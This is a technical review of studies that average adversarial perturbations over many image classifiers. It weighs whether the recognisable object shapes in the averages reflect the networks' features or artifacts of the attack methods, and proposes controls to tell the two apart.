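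Suppose that at some pixel every perturbation contains the same small change $s$ plus a random error with standard deviation $\sigma$. If the errors are independent, their variances add, so the sum of $N$ errors has variance $N\sigma^2$. The average is the sum divided by $N$, so its error has variance $N\sigma^2/N^2 = \sigma^2/N$ and standard deviation $\sigma/\sqrt{N}$. If $s$ is −0.001 and $\sigma$ is 0.01, the error in a single perturbation is ten times as large as the change. Averaging 2,700 perturbations reduces the error to about 0.0002, a fifth of the change, which is small enough for the change to be visible.

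The errors are unlikely to be fully independent, however, because ten copies attacked on the same network share that network's quirks. If half of the variance came from the network and half from the individual run, averaging would reduce the error by a factor of 22 instead of 52. Menn, Feng and Lee saw something of this kind, a faint checkerboard pattern, when they added up the perturbations from 1,000 noisy copies of a picture on a single network. Averaging doesn't reduce errors that all 270 networks have in common, however many perturbations are included.

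The added noise can also change the network's scores, and sometimes its answer, before the attack begins. Menn and colleagues therefore corrected the scores on each noisy copy by a fixed amount, so every attack started from the clean picture's scores.

### Recognising the object

The main experiment used 200 ImageNet pictures, the first ten validation images from each of 20 classes such as great white shark, lemon, pizza and bullet train. Menn and colleagues downloaded 274 trained networks of many designs. They attacked 270 and kept four for testing: VGG-16, ResNet-50, DenseNet-121 and BN-Inception. As a baseline, they also made ordinary perturbations using ResNet-50 alone. They used three untargeted gradient attacks, BIM, Carlini–Wagner and DeepFool.

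The single-network perturbations looked like noise, but the averaged ones resembled a negative of the object in the picture. Menn and colleagues call this the masking effect, which is unrelated to gradient masking. Such a perturbation lowers the contrast of the features that identify the object. Suppose a network gives a weight of +10 to a bright pixel and −10 to the dark pixel next to it. Pixel values of 0.9 and 0.1 add 8 to the score of the correct class. A perturbation of −0.02 and +0.02 changes the values to 0.88 and 0.12, which lowers the contribution to 7.6.

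To test whether people could recognise the objects, the researchers flipped the sign of the 200 averaged BIM perturbations and rescaled them to look like photographs. They split the resulting images into four groups of 50, and twelve people labelled each group, choosing from the 20 classes. The average accuracy was 80.7%, excluding the best and worst result in each group, compared with 5% for guessing.

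Choosing from 20 answers is easier than naming an unknown object. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* warns about this in a related experiment, in which people guess which wrong label a network will give to an adversarial image. People agreed only weakly with the network, and that agreement seemed to come from guesses based on colour and the limited set of answers. By contrast, *Humans can decipher adversarial images* found reliable agreement across several kinds of image. In the test by Menn and colleagues, a patch of yellow might be enough to pick "lemon". But someone who narrowed every picture down to two classes and then guessed would score only 50%, so most of the perturbations must have contained more than a vague hint. Nobody ran the same test on single-network perturbations or on the other attacks.

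For those comparisons, Menn and colleagues used VGG-16, which had not contributed to the averages. They gave it the rescaled perturbations at half strength, which improved its accuracy, and took the highest-scoring of the 20 classes as its answer. They ran similar tests on CIFAR-10 and MNIST, where random guessing is right 10% of the time. Each cell shows the accuracy on single-network perturbations, then on averaged ones.

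| Attack | ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| BIM | 5.5% → 56.0% | 9% → 63% | 18% → 57% |
| Carlini–Wagner | 4.5% → 38.0% | 10% → 46% | 46% → 44% |
| DeepFool | 5.0% → 38.0% | 10% → 21% | 17% → 68% |

Averaging helped in eight of the nine cases. The exception is the Carlini–Wagner attack on MNIST, whose single perturbations already showed clear digits. The MNIST networks all had the same design and differed only in their random starting weights, so the effect doesn't require a variety of designs.

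A network can give the correct answer without recognising anything. Menn, Feng and Lee noticed that networks labelled the averaged perturbations of CIFAR-10 cats as "cat", although the outlines were hard to see. They then gave four networks 100 images of pure noise. One network answered "cat" every time, another answered "bird" every time, and the other two mostly answered "cat". A default answer like this is right only for images of its own class, so it could account for at most about ten percentage points of the accuracy on CIFAR-10 and five on ImageNet. The accuracies for BIM are far too high to come from this alone, but DeepFool's 21% on CIFAR-10 is much weaker evidence of recognition.

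### Do the recognisable parts fool the networks?

Menn and colleagues tested whether the recognisable patterns were a harmless by-product of the attack by adding the perturbations back to the pictures and measuring the accuracy of the four test networks. Before adding them, they replaced every value in each perturbation with +0.02 or −0.02, according to its sign, so that all perturbations had the same size.

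| Perturbation added | BIM | Carlini–Wagner | DeepFool |
|---|---|---|---|
| From ResNet-50 alone | 63.3% | 77.0% | 68.3% |
| Averaged | 13.2% | 19.7% | 15.2% |

The networks were 81.8% accurate without any perturbation and 82.0% accurate with random changes of the same size. The row for ResNet-50 alone leaves out ResNet-50's own accuracy, which BIM reduced to 0.0%. The averaged BIM perturbation reduced it to 13.0%. Averaging therefore made the attack slightly weaker against ResNet-50 but much stronger against the other networks.

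Menn and colleagues take this to indicate that averaging does not alter the essence of the perturbations. But this test used the perturbations after the sign step, while people had recognised pictures of the averages before it. If the average is −0.004 on a shark's fin and +0.00001 in the water beside it, the fin stands out clearly. The sign step changes these values to −0.02 and +0.02, which makes the faint leftover in the water as strong as the fin.

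Menn and colleagues next separated each object from its background, using outlines from ImageNet-S, a version of ImageNet in which people have marked the pixels that belong to each object. They kept only the part of the averaged perturbation inside the outline, or only the part outside it, again with every value at ±0.02. The inside part lowered average accuracy from 81.8% to between 32.2% and 37.0%, depending on the attack. The outside part lowered it only to between 60.6% and 69.0%, although it covered about 55% of the picture on average.

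Strengthening the background part made little difference. Menn and colleagues repeated the experiment without the added noise, raising the size of the changes in steps from 0.01 to 0.1. At 0.1, five times the usual size, the inside part reduced accuracy to as little as 11.3%, while accuracy with the background part levelled off at 61.4 to 66.9%.

The background also contributes, since adding it to the inside part lowers accuracy from 32.2–37.0% to the 13.2–19.7% of the complete perturbation. The test by Menn and colleagues is good evidence that changes to the object cause most of the drop in accuracy, and since random changes of the same size barely lower it, the pattern of the changes must matter. But they count everything inside the outline as a human-identifiable feature, including any noise, so the test does not isolate the part of the pattern that people recognise.

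Menn, Feng and Lee came closer to that by deleting the weak values instead of the background. They set every value smaller than the perturbation's average size to zero, which removed most of the visible noise, and the remaining pattern still fooled networks. ResNet-50, for example, classified a wallet as a mailbag. They give examples on ImageNet but no success rate. An accuracy figure for all 200 pictures would have tested the hypothesis more directly than the outlines did.

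### How similar the attacks become

If all the attacks weaken the same important features, their averaged perturbations should look alike. Menn and colleagues measured how alike they were with cosine similarity, the inner product of two perturbations divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 for the same pattern at any strength and about 0 for two unrelated patterns. They compared only the part of each averaged perturbation inside the object's outline.

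| Perturbations compared | Similarity between attacks |
|---|---|
| One network | 0.13–0.31 |
| 270 networks, no added noise | 0.40–0.58 |
| 270 networks, ten noisy copies each | 0.43–0.64 |

The rise in similarity from one network to 270 fits the hypothesis, but the small further rise from the noisy copies suggests a limit. Suppose two averaged perturbations have a similarity of 0.5 because they share a pattern and each also contains independent noise. The noise in each then has the same squared length as the pattern. Averaging ten times as many independent runs would cut the noise's squared length to a tenth and raise the similarity to 1/(1 + 0.1), or 0.91. In the experiment, the similarity hardly rose. Either each attack leaves a steady pattern of its own, or most of the remaining noise is specific to each combination of attack and network, so more copies on the same networks cannot remove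 it. Attacking more networks would help distinguish these two explanations.

These similarities almost certainly cover only the three gradient attacks, because Menn and colleagues averaged them over all 200 pictures and ran the search attacks on far fewer.

### The Square Attack without its stripes

The search attacks are an important test of the hypothesis because they don't follow gradients. If the shape of the object appeared only in perturbations made with backpropagation, it might come from the gradients rather than from whatever fools a network. Menn and colleagues ran both search attacks on the same 270 networks, without adding noise to the pictures.

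The experiment used the $l_\infty$ version of the Square Attack with a budget of 0.05 and a starting share of 0.1 of the picture's area, so the first squares are 71 pixels wide in a 224-pixel picture. Each average combines 27,000 perturbations, and the 40 pictures include two from each class.

They also started each search from the unchanged picture instead of the usual vertical stripes, so that the stripes could not affect the result. At this budget the stripes alone often fool a network, as Andriushchenko and colleagues found with VGG-16, so many runs would have ended before the search tested a single square. Without the stripes, at least one square has to lower the loss before the attack can succeed.

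Large squares can add up to the shape of a frog or a teapot because the attack keeps a square only if it lowers the loss. Suppose that darkening a bright object lowers the loss and brightening it raises the loss. The squares kept on the object will then mostly be dark, while those on an unimportant part of the background will be dark or bright about equally often and cancel out in the average. If 55% of the runs lower a pixel's value by 0.05 and 45% raise it by 0.05, the average change is −0.005. With 27,000 independent runs, the random error would be only about 0.0003. The edges of the squares also fall in different places in every run, so the average can show finer detail than any one large square.

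In the published pictures, the averaged Square Attack perturbations do show the object as a negative, as the gradient attacks did.

### Three pixels at a time

The "one-pixel" attack in this experiment changed three pixels per run, and each average combines 2,700 runs. The published averages, which come from a set of ten pictures of different classes, also show the masking effect.

The averages must be very sparse, however. Three pixels in each of 2,700 runs make at most 8,100 changed pixels, while a 224 by 224 picture has 50,176, so at least 84% of the picture would remain unchanged. Most of the changed pixels would have changed in only one or a few runs, so by the square-root rule, averaging can remove little noise at any single pixel.

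The shape has to come from groups of neighbouring dots. If the changed pixels were spread evenly, a block of 20 by 20 pixels would contain about 65 of them, and a viewer looking at the whole block would see something like their average. The dots could form a shape by clustering on the object, by having colours opposite to the object's, or both. Some clustering is likely, since Zhao and colleagues found 60 to 71% of vulnerable pixels on the object in CIFAR-10 images, but the word "negative" refers to colour. Separate maps of the dots' positions and colour changes would show how much each contributes.

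Menn and colleagues give no success rate for either search attack, and they don't say whether failed runs went into the averages. The omission matters most for the three-pixel attack, which may fail often on ImageNet, where changing a single pixel fooled networks on only 7 to 15% of pictures. A failed run still ends with a best candidate, which may show where the network is sensitive but not what fools it.

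### Uneven evidence

For the search attacks, Menn and colleagues published only pictures as evidence, without any of the measurements they made for the gradient attacks.

| | Gradient attacks | Square Attack | Three-pixel attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pictures attacked | 200 | 40 | 10 |
| Perturbations per average | 2,700 | 27,000 | 2,700 |
| Recognition by people | 80.7% (BIM only) | not reported | not reported |
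| Recognition by VGG-16 | 38.0–56.0% | not reported | not reported |
| Accuracy under the averaged perturbation | 13.2–19.7% | not reported | not reported |
| Accuracy under the part inside the outline | 32.2–37.0% | not reported | not reported |
| Similarity to other attacks | 0.43–0.64 | not reported | not reported |

The pictures still provide some evidence. For the additional examples in their appendix, Menn and colleagues used the first image of a class by file name, which left less room for choosing the most striking results. But a reader who sees the original photograph next to the perturbation already knows what shape to look for, while the people in the recognition test had only the perturbation and a list of classes.

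Computing time explains why there are so few averages, but not why the measurements are missing. Testing the 40 finished Square Attack averages on VGG-16 would have taken only 40 forward passes. If the network had recognised 20 of them, the true rate could plausibly have been anywhere from 34% to 66%, well above the 5% expected from guessing. With ten pictures, five correct answers would give a wider range of 19% to 81%, but would still rule out guessing.

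### Adding features of another class

All of these results come from untargeted attacks, which can succeed by weakening the evidence for the correct class. A targeted attack also has to add evidence for a particular wrong class. Menn and colleagues call the appearance of these new features the generation effect.

When the Carlini–Wagner attack was used to get a Siamese cat classified as a tiger, the averaged perturbation made the fur more orange, strengthened the stripes and changed the eyes from blue to orange. When the attack was used to get a hen classified as a cock, the averaged perturbation made the crest larger and redder and the feathers more colourful.

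Menn and colleagues chose these pairs because the classes are close. When the classes are further apart, as with a car and a snake, there are many ways to make one look more like the other. The changes differ from network to network, so they tend to cancel in the average. This explanation may be correct, but it makes the hypothesis harder to refute for targeted attacks, since a failure to find recognisable features can always be attributed to cancellation. Menn and colleagues ran the search attacks only in untargeted mode, so those attacks provide no evidence here.

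Universal perturbations give a similar result. A universal perturbation is a single change that has to work on many pictures, whereas Menn and colleagues averaged over many networks for one picture. Park, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *On Distinctive Properties of Universal Perturbations*, found that targeted universal perturbations have structure that fits human perception better than ordinary targeted ones do; for example, the signal is concentrated in particular regions. They also found that universal perturbations make less use of non-robust features, which are patterns that help a network predict the class but mean nothing to people. This is a reason for caution about the averages, because if making a perturbation work more widely favours recognisable features, an average may contain a larger share of them than the individual perturbations do.

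### What the hypothesis might explain

Menn and colleagues use their hypothesis to explain some older findings, including that a perturbation made for one network often fools another. They argue that this happens because both networks rely on some of the same visible features. The large drop in accuracy on the four test networks fits this explanation.

Menn and colleagues also suggest why adversarially trained networks have clearer gradients. Such training tends to shorten the gradient, which removes noise and spreads the weight across all the pixels that carry a feature. Suppose two pixels always have the same value and their weights must add up to 1. Weights of 1 and 0 have a length of 1, while weights of 0.5 and 0.5 give the same output with a length of 0.71. The shorter weights include both pixels, so the gradient shows more of the feature. They worked this out for a linear classifier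 and did not test it on trained networks.

In 2019, Ilyas and colleagues trained networks on adversarial examples labelled with the incorrect classes the attacks had targeted. These networks reached up to 63.3% accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures, according to Menn, Feng and Lee, so the perturbations must have contained information about the target classes. Ilyas and colleagues attributed this information to non-robust features, while Menn and colleagues suggest that some of it comes from recognisable features. Accuracy alone doesn't show which explanation is right, because a network can learn from either kind of feature.

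### Replications and later work

Nobody appears to have published an independent replication of the averaging experiment, for either the gradient or the search attacks. The 2022 and 2023 papers give the same results for recognition and attack strength, down to the decimal, so they do not count as two experiments. They list different settings for the untargeted Carlini–Wagner attack, which anyone repeating the work would have to resolve. The 2022 paper includes no search attacks. It describes bright or dark halos around the objects in many averages, on both ImageNet and CIFAR-10, and leaves their cause open.

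In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) found that small perturbations designed to fool networks can also sway people's judgements. This supports the idea that people and networks respond to some of the same features, but it does not identify them. In *Theoretical Understanding of Learning from Adversarial Perturbations*, Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki (2024) studied mathematically how perturbations that look like noise can contain features of a class. People may not be able to recognise these features.

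*Ensemble everything everywhere* (2024) describes a classifier that combines information from several scales. Attacks on it change the picture in ways people can interpret, even without averaging. But this classifier was built to be more robust, so its perturbations are weak evidence about those that fool ordinary networks. A direct replication of the search experiments could start with only a few dozen networks and measure how recognition improves as the average includes more of them.

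## Does the average show the object, or the method?

Menn and colleagues see the shape of the object in their averages and infer that attacks work by altering the object's features. This follows only if the shape comes from how the classifiers respond, not from how the attack makes its changes. The pattern that remains after averaging must also be what fools each network, rather than a minor part that all the perturbations share.

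### What an average of accepted changes computes

Suppose a random search proposes a tiny change $\delta$ to a picture, drawing each value in $\delta$ independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation $\sigma$. The change alters the loss by about $\langle g, \delta \rangle$, where $g$ is the gradient of the loss. The search keeps the change if this number is negative.

Each change has a part that lies along the gradient and a part at right angles to it. Acceptance depends only on the part along the gradient, so the other part stays random and averages out to zero. The part along the gradient is a normally distributed number, and the search keeps only the negative half of its distribution. The mean of that half is $-\sigma\sqrt{2/\pi}$, or about $-0.8\sigma$. Therefore

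$$\mathbb{E}[\delta \mid \text{accepted}] = -\sigma \sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\; \frac{g}{\|g\|_2}.$$

The average of the accepted changes points exactly against the gradient, although the search never computed one.

In a 224 by 224 colour image, a single accepted change is about $388\sigma$ long, and only $0.8\sigma$ of that lies along the gradient. The rest is random. Averaging shrinks the random part, but it takes about 236,000 accepted changes, and twice as many queries, to make it as short as the part along the gradient. Backpropagation gives the exact gradient for about as much computation as three queries.

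Roith and colleagues prove a related result for two other search methods, both of which take a weighted average of random changes. With many samples and small steps, this average approximates the gradient direction. The natural evolution strategy weights each change by its loss, and consensus hopping weights it by an exponential function of the loss. Random search uses a cruder weight, which is 1 if the loss falls and 0 if it doesn't.

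The Square Attack changes a whole square at once, so it tests the sum of the slopes in the square, not the slope at each pixel. Suppose a strip of six grey pixels has slopes of −1, −1, 4, 4, −1 and −1, and an attack raises or lowers two neighbouring pixels by one step. The slopes of the five pairs sum to −2, 3, 8, 3 and −2, so the attack accepts increases in the first and last pairs and decreases in the middle three. Averaged over the pairs that contain each pixel, the changes are +1, 0, −1, −1, 0 and +1. The average is therefore a blurred map of gradient signs. The middle two pixels have the right sign, but the pixels on either side of them average to zero, and the fourfold difference in slope has disappeared.

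Colour blurs the map further, because whether a square is accepted depends on the combined effect of all three channels. If one channel's slopes add up to more than those of the other two together, its sign alone determines whether the square is accepted, and the signs of the others stay random. Otherwise, any given channel has the loss-lowering sign in three out of four accepted squares.

This describes small first steps from an unaltered picture. In a real attack, the steps are larger, later squares overwrite earlier ones, and the gradient changes along the way, so the final perturbation follows the gradient map only roughly.

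### SmoothGrad, RISE and reverse correlation

Earlier work had shown that averaging gradients brings out objects. In *SmoothGrad*, Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) added random noise to copies of a picture, computed the gradient of the class score for each copy, and averaged the results. About 50 copies were enough, with noise of 10 to 20% of the brightness range. They suggested that the gradient fluctuates sharply with changes to the picture too small for people to notice, so a single gradient consists largely of meaningless local variation. In a random sample of 200 images, they found the averaged gradients consistently clearer than the raw ones.

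Menn and colleagues took the use of noisy copies from Smilkov and colleagues' SmoothGrad, with only 2% noise for BIM. Since BIM builds its perturbation from the signs of successive gradients, their averaged BIM perturbation is close to a SmoothGrad map of 270 networks. Their new claim is about the signs. Smilkov and colleagues got clearer ImageNet maps by discarding them, because a bright ball on a dark background and a dark ball on a bright one have opposite gradients. The masking effect depends on this reversal of sign.

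A similar map is possible without gradients. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, dimmed random parts of a picture, recorded the class score each time, and averaged the masks:

$$S(\lambda) \approx \frac{1}{\mathbb{E}[M]\, N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} f(x \odot M_i)\, M_i(\lambda)$$

Here $M_i(\lambda)$ is 1 if mask $i$ leaves pixel $\lambda$ visible and 0 if it blacks the pixel out, and $f$ is the score for the class. If the score for "goldfish" is high whenever the fish is visible, the fish's pixels get high values. Petsiuk and colleagues drew the masks on a coarse grid and enlarged them smoothly, partly because masking pixels independently can act like an adversarial perturbation.

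Psychologists use the same calculation to study people and call it reverse correlation. A participant looks at many images of random noise and answers a question about each, such as whether it contains a face. The average of the noise patterns that drew a "yes" shows which parts of an image influence the participant's answers. The method requires noise that is unrelated to the picture being studied. If the noise were always darker where a certain face was bright, the average would show that face whatever the participant answered.

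The averages from search attacks therefore give limited independent confirmation. The attacks use only the classifier's scores, so a fault in backpropagation cannot have produced the shape. They also make changes of a realistic size, whereas a gradient describes the effect of only very small ones. But if search recovers a blurred copy of the gradient map with more computation, the two should agree whether or not the map shows what fools the network. Menn and colleagues have not published the similarity between their search averages and their gradient averages, which would show how much of the map the two share.

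### A negative made without a classifier

The one-pixel attack does not meet the condition that the changes have no connection with the picture. It overwrites a pixel instead of adding something to it, so the size of the change depends on the pixel's original value. Menn and colleagues cite the open-source library torchattacks for their attack implementations. In the library's current version, the attack replaces each colour value of a chosen pixel with a new value between 0 and 1, whatever the old value was.

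Suppose the new value $v$ is uniformly random and independent of the old value $x$, and the attack hits a given pixel with probability $q$. The mean change at that pixel is

$$q\,\mathbb{E}[v - x] = q\,(0.5 - x).$$

On average, a bright pixel with a value of 0.9 changes by $-0.4q$, a dark one with a value of 0.1 changes by $+0.4q$, and a mid-grey one does not change. The average change is therefore a negative of the photograph, even though no classifier was involved. The sign reversal and rescaling that Menn and colleagues use for display would turn this negative back into the photograph.

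The new values don't have to be uniform. If they average 0.3 everywhere, the mean change is $q(0.3 - x)$, and rescaling removes the difference.

The effect would be visible even with three changed pixels per run. A uniformly random value has a standard deviation of 0.29, so the mean of the roughly 65 changed pixels in a 20-by-20-pixel block has an error of about 0.04. On average, the changed pixels would differ from the original by −0.40 in a bright block and by +0.40 in a dark one. The average would therefore contain a coarse thumbnail of the photograph, about 11 by 11 blocks.

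The real attack selects its pixels, and selection could strengthen this effect even if the network recognised nothing, because large changes tend to move the scores more than small ones. If the search always chose black or white, whichever was further from the old value, a pixel at 0.9 would change by −0.9 instead of −0.4. The average would then be an even stronger negative, even for a network that responded only to the size of a change.

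This calculation identifies a possible contribution to the published averages but does not refute them. The search may also favour pixels on the object, or colours that depend on what the network has learned. Anyone with the averages could check for such an effect. Overwriting alone would reproduce the background as faithfully as the object, so an object that stands out while a varied background fades would be evidence that the network contributes something.

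Overwriting cannot explain the averages from the gradient attacks, because these attacks add small changes to the existing pixel values. Some of those averages contain shapes that are not in the original image. For a handwritten 1, Menn and colleagues found a blurred 4 in the averaged BIM perturbation and a clear 7 in the Carlini–Wagner one. For a CIFAR-10 dog, the average showed mainly the face, whereas a negative of the image would have shown the whole picture.

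### Clipping near black and white

Menn and colleagues had noticed a related problem. An attack that clips its images to the valid range can darken a white pixel but cannot brighten it, so the average change there is negative. After the sign reversal, the pixel looks bright, as it does in the photograph. In their example, the averaged BIM perturbation for a lemon had brighter colours and more lemon-like contours when they clipped each perturbation. To keep this false resemblance out of their results, they did not clip their adversarial examples.

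In the Square Attack, clipping has an effect only within the budget's distance of black or white. The table gives the mean change for a budget of 0.05 if the attack raises and lowers a pixel equally often:

| Original value | Change when raised | Change when lowered | Mean change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | +0.05 | −0.05 | 0 |
| 0.96 | +0.04 | −0.05 | −0.005 |
| 0.98 | +0.02 | −0.05 | −0.015 |
| 1.00 | 0 | −0.05 | −0.025 |

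On a white background, clipping alone could produce a mean change of −0.025. If an attack lowered a mid-grey pixel 55 times out of 100 and raised it the other 45, the mean change would be −0.005, a fifth as large.

It is unclear whether the search attacks avoided this. The statement about not clipping is general, but its example comes from BIM. When Menn and colleagues describe their Square Attack settings, they mention replacing the initial stripes and say nothing about clipping. The current torchattacks code clips the starting image and every candidate to the valid range, so they would have had to remove that step to avoid clipping. The one-pixel attack has no such step, because its search only proposes values between 0 and 1, so a rule against clipping does not prevent the overwriting effect.

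Other details of the code also matter for a replication. A failed Square Attack run returns the original picture, which adds nothing to the average, while a failed one-pixel run returns its best candidate. The Square Attack code also resets its random seed at the start of every call, to 0 by default, so a hundred calls with the default seed on one network and one picture would repeat the same search. Attacking a hundred copies in one batch would not help, because the code applies the same squares to every picture in the batch. Menn and colleagues may well have changed the seed, but they do not list it among their settings, and the library may have changed since 2023.

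### Controls that would decide

Four controls would help to separate the effect of the method from that of the classifiers.

| Control | If the method makes the shape | If the classifiers make the shape |
|---|---|---|
| Random changes with no selection | The shape appears | Only noise appears |
| Map of the new colours in the one-pixel attack, instead of the changes | Even grey | A negative of the object |
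| Map of the changed positions, without colours | Similar for every picture | Different for each object |
| Attacks on untrained networks | The shape appears | Only noise appears |

The control without selection needs no queries. It is also a better baseline for recognition than the 5% expected from guessing. If people could name the object in 60% of these control pictures, a score of 60% on the real averages would be no evidence about the networks.

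Mapping the new colours requires only the stored results of the original runs. If the new values are unrelated to the old ones, their average is the same everywhere, and the thumbnail disappears. However, this control would not remove the effect of a preference for large changes, because the search would still choose dark values for bright pixels. The position map does not use colour. Successful pixels tend to lie near the centre of the picture, so a match with an object in the middle is weak evidence. The comparison should therefore include objects with different shapes and positions.

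The idea of testing untrained networks comes from Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues' *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). They replaced the trained weights of an Inception v3 network with random ones, layer by layer from the output down, and checked whether its saliency maps changed. Plain gradient maps did, but maps from Guided Backpropagation, a popular method, stayed almost the same. In a second test, they trained networks on randomly shuffled labels. Such networks can memorise the training pictures but learn nothing general about the classes.

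Two of the methods in effect multiply the gradient by the picture, and the outline of a bird remained visible in their maps after many layers had been randomised, even though the signs of the values had become unrelated to those in the original map. An edge detector, which uses no network, gave similar pictures. Adebayo and colleagues warn that an observer can easily mistake such edges for an explanation of the prediction. The test is still in use, and *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies it to a type of vision transformer.

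Plain gradients passed the tests, which gives some reason to trust the averages from the gradient attacks. But Adebayo and colleagues tested maps from one network at a time, and an average over 270 networks might behave differently. They also showed that edges appear in the gradient of a one-layer convolutional network with random weights, because the pattern of active filter positions differs at edges. All convolutional networks might share some of this sensitivity to edges, and averaging over networks wouldn't remove the shared part.

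An untrained network has no correct answers, so the researcher would have to attack whichever class it happens to predict. This choice alone adds a faint negative of the picture to the average. Suppose we have linear classifiers with independent random weights of standard deviation $s$, and we measure pixel values from mid-grey. If we keep only the classifiers that give the picture $x$ a positive score, their mean weights are $s\sqrt{2/\pi}\,x/\|x\|_2$, by the same calculation as for accepted changes. This mean is a copy of the picture, and an attack that lowers the score moves in the opposite direction. In an average over 270 such classifiers, the copy would have a length of $0.8s$ and the remaining noise about $24s$, so the copy would be too faint to see. In real networks, the gradients at neighbouring pixels are not independent, and the effect could be larger, which the researcher could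 measure by running the control.

### Features that people cannot see

Even if the classifiers produce the shape, the attacks might still work mainly by other means. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, give the best-known alternative account. They define a feature as any function $f$ that turns a picture into a number. With two classes, labelled $y = +1$ and $y = -1$, a feature is useful if it agrees with the label on average, and robustly useful if it still does after the worst perturbation within the budget:

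$$\mathbb{E}[\,y\, f(x)\,] \ge \rho > 0, \qquad \mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\delta}\; y\, f(x + \delta)\Big] \ge \gamma > 0.$$

Suppose a faint texture agrees with the label by 0.3 on average, and an attacker can shift it by 0.5. That would bring the agreement down to −0.2, so the texture is useful but not robust. If the animal's shape agrees with the label by 0.8 on average, and the attacker can shift it by only 0.1 with the same budget, the shape is robust. Ordinary training rewards a network for using both. On this account, perturbations look like noise because they change real regularities in the data that people cannot see.

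The main evidence is the network that learned to classify ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures from adversarial examples labelled with the attack's target classes. It reached 63.3% accuracy when Ilyas and colleagues chose those classes at random. In a harder version, they used the same target for every picture in a class, so every dog, for example, might be labelled "frog". A network that learned to recognise the visible dogs would then call ordinary dogs frogs. The network trained on these pictures still reached 43.7% accuracy on ordinary ones, so the faint perturbations often outweighed the visible objects.

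Both this account and the one Menn and colleagues propose, based on recognisable features, depend on the network responding to patterns too faint for people to notice. They differ on whether people would recognise the patterns if they were stronger. One could test this by splitting each perturbation into the part that lies along the average and the remainder, and training a separate network on each. If the network trained only on the remainders could classify ordinary pictures, recognisable features in the average could not be the whole explanation.

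Ilyas and colleagues also argue that building assumptions into explanations to make them easier to interpret can hide features the network really uses, and they cite SmoothGrad, an averaging method, as an example. Smilkov and colleagues had themselves acknowledged that the noise in a gradient might reflect how the network classifies. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) still describes this as uncertain. If the noise does matter to the network, averaging hides part of what causes the classification.

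Later work has made the two accounts less distinct. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) proposes that many non-robust features respond to small pieces of features that people recognise, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. If so, a single perturbation could look meaningless while an average of many shows the whole animal.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, found that non-robust features are much less useful outside ordinary training with labels. They made one version of Tiny-ImageNet, a smaller ImageNet, with mainly robust features and another with mainly non-robust features. With labels, networks trained on the non-robust version reached 64.5% of the accuracy they reached on the normal pictures. With contrastive learning, which trains a network to match different views of the same picture without labels, they reached only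 7.4%, compared with 77.5% for the robust version. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to one kind of training. But ordinary classifiers are trained that way, so attacks on them can still exploit the shortcuts.

### What 270 networks share

Averaging the perturbations for many networks keeps what they have in common, which may not be what fools any one network. Suppose a network classifies a picture correctly by a margin of 4. Its perturbation has a part shared with other networks, which lowers the margin by 1, and a part specific to this network, which lowers it by 5. Only the specific part is enough to fool the network by itself. Averaging removes the specific parts. If the researcher then makes the remaining pattern six times as strong, it lowers the margin by 6 and can fool all of the networks. The average would show the object and be a powerful attack,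 even though the shared part accounted for only a sixth of the original effect.

Menn and colleagues strengthened their averages by setting every value to ±0.02, so the strength of the resulting attack does not show how the individual perturbations worked. Their results suggest that much of the individual perturbations' effect was specific to ResNet-50. The BIM perturbations that reduced ResNet-50's accuracy to zero lowered VGG-16's only from 79.0% to 67.5%, BN-Inception's from 81.5% to 64.0%, and DenseNet-121's from 83.5% to 58.5%.

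Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, measured how common weaknesses specific to one network are. They attacked a CIFAR-10 ResNet-50 with PGD and gave the successful adversarial examples to four more networks of the same design, trained from different random starting weights. They compared the four networks' average output before and after the attack. On their scale for this change, 1 is the typical difference between ordinary pictures of the two classes, and a value near 0 means the perturbation hardly affected the other networks.

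| Perturbation budget | Successful attacks with a difference below 0.10 |
|---|---|
| 1/255 | 64.3% |
| 3/255 | 39.6% |
| 5/255 | 14.5% |
| 8/255 | 0.2% |

At the smallest budget, most successful attacks exploited a weakness of one particular network, which an average over networks would largely miss. At larger budgets, nearly all of them affected the other networks too. This is encouraging for Menn and colleagues, who used BIM budgets of about 5/255 on ImageNet and 8/255 on CIFAR-10. But networks of one design have more in common than 270 networks of many designs do, and the attacks in the table were targeted. Crawford and colleagues also interpret the shared effect as evidence of non-robust features, so a perturbation can affect many networks without containing anything that people would recognise.

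An attack can succeed by exploiting weaknesses specific to one network. Crawford and colleagues also made perturbations designed to fool one network while leaving the others' predictions unchanged. These produced the chosen wrong label on 98.1% of test images, but they were fragile. After small random flips, crops, rotations and colour changes, the network gave the original label again for 85.7% of the images, compared with 4.5% for ordinary PGD perturbations.

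A direct test of the averages would remove the shared pattern from each perturbation. For each network, a researcher could average the perturbations from the other 269, subtract the part of the network's own perturbation that lies along this average, and check whether the remainder still fools the network. If the remainder usually did, the visible shape would be unnecessary for the attack. The researcher should also test the shared part alone at its original strength. If the perturbations were already stored, both tests would take only 540 forward passes per picture for each attack.

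### What people see in adversarial images

People can sometimes guess how a network will misclassify an image, but their success depends on the images and on how researchers measure agreement. Zhou and Firestone's 2019 study, *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, included synthetic pictures that other researchers had described as totally unrecognisable to people. Participants saw each picture with the network's label and one other label, and chose the network's label 74% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

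The same study reported that, in some experiments, close to 90% of participants agreed with the network more often than chance would predict. Weak agreement could produce this result. If every participant had a 60% chance of choosing the network's label on each of 48 two-choice questions, about 90% of them would choose it more than half of the time. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* reanalysed the data and also found agreement above chance, but its new experiments with other adversarial images showed that people and networks can interpret them in completely different ways. The paper's published peer reviews discuss at length the difference between how many participants agree with the network above chance and how often they agree with it. Firestone, one of the reviewers, argued that even weak agreement refutes the claim that the pictures are totally unrecognisable.

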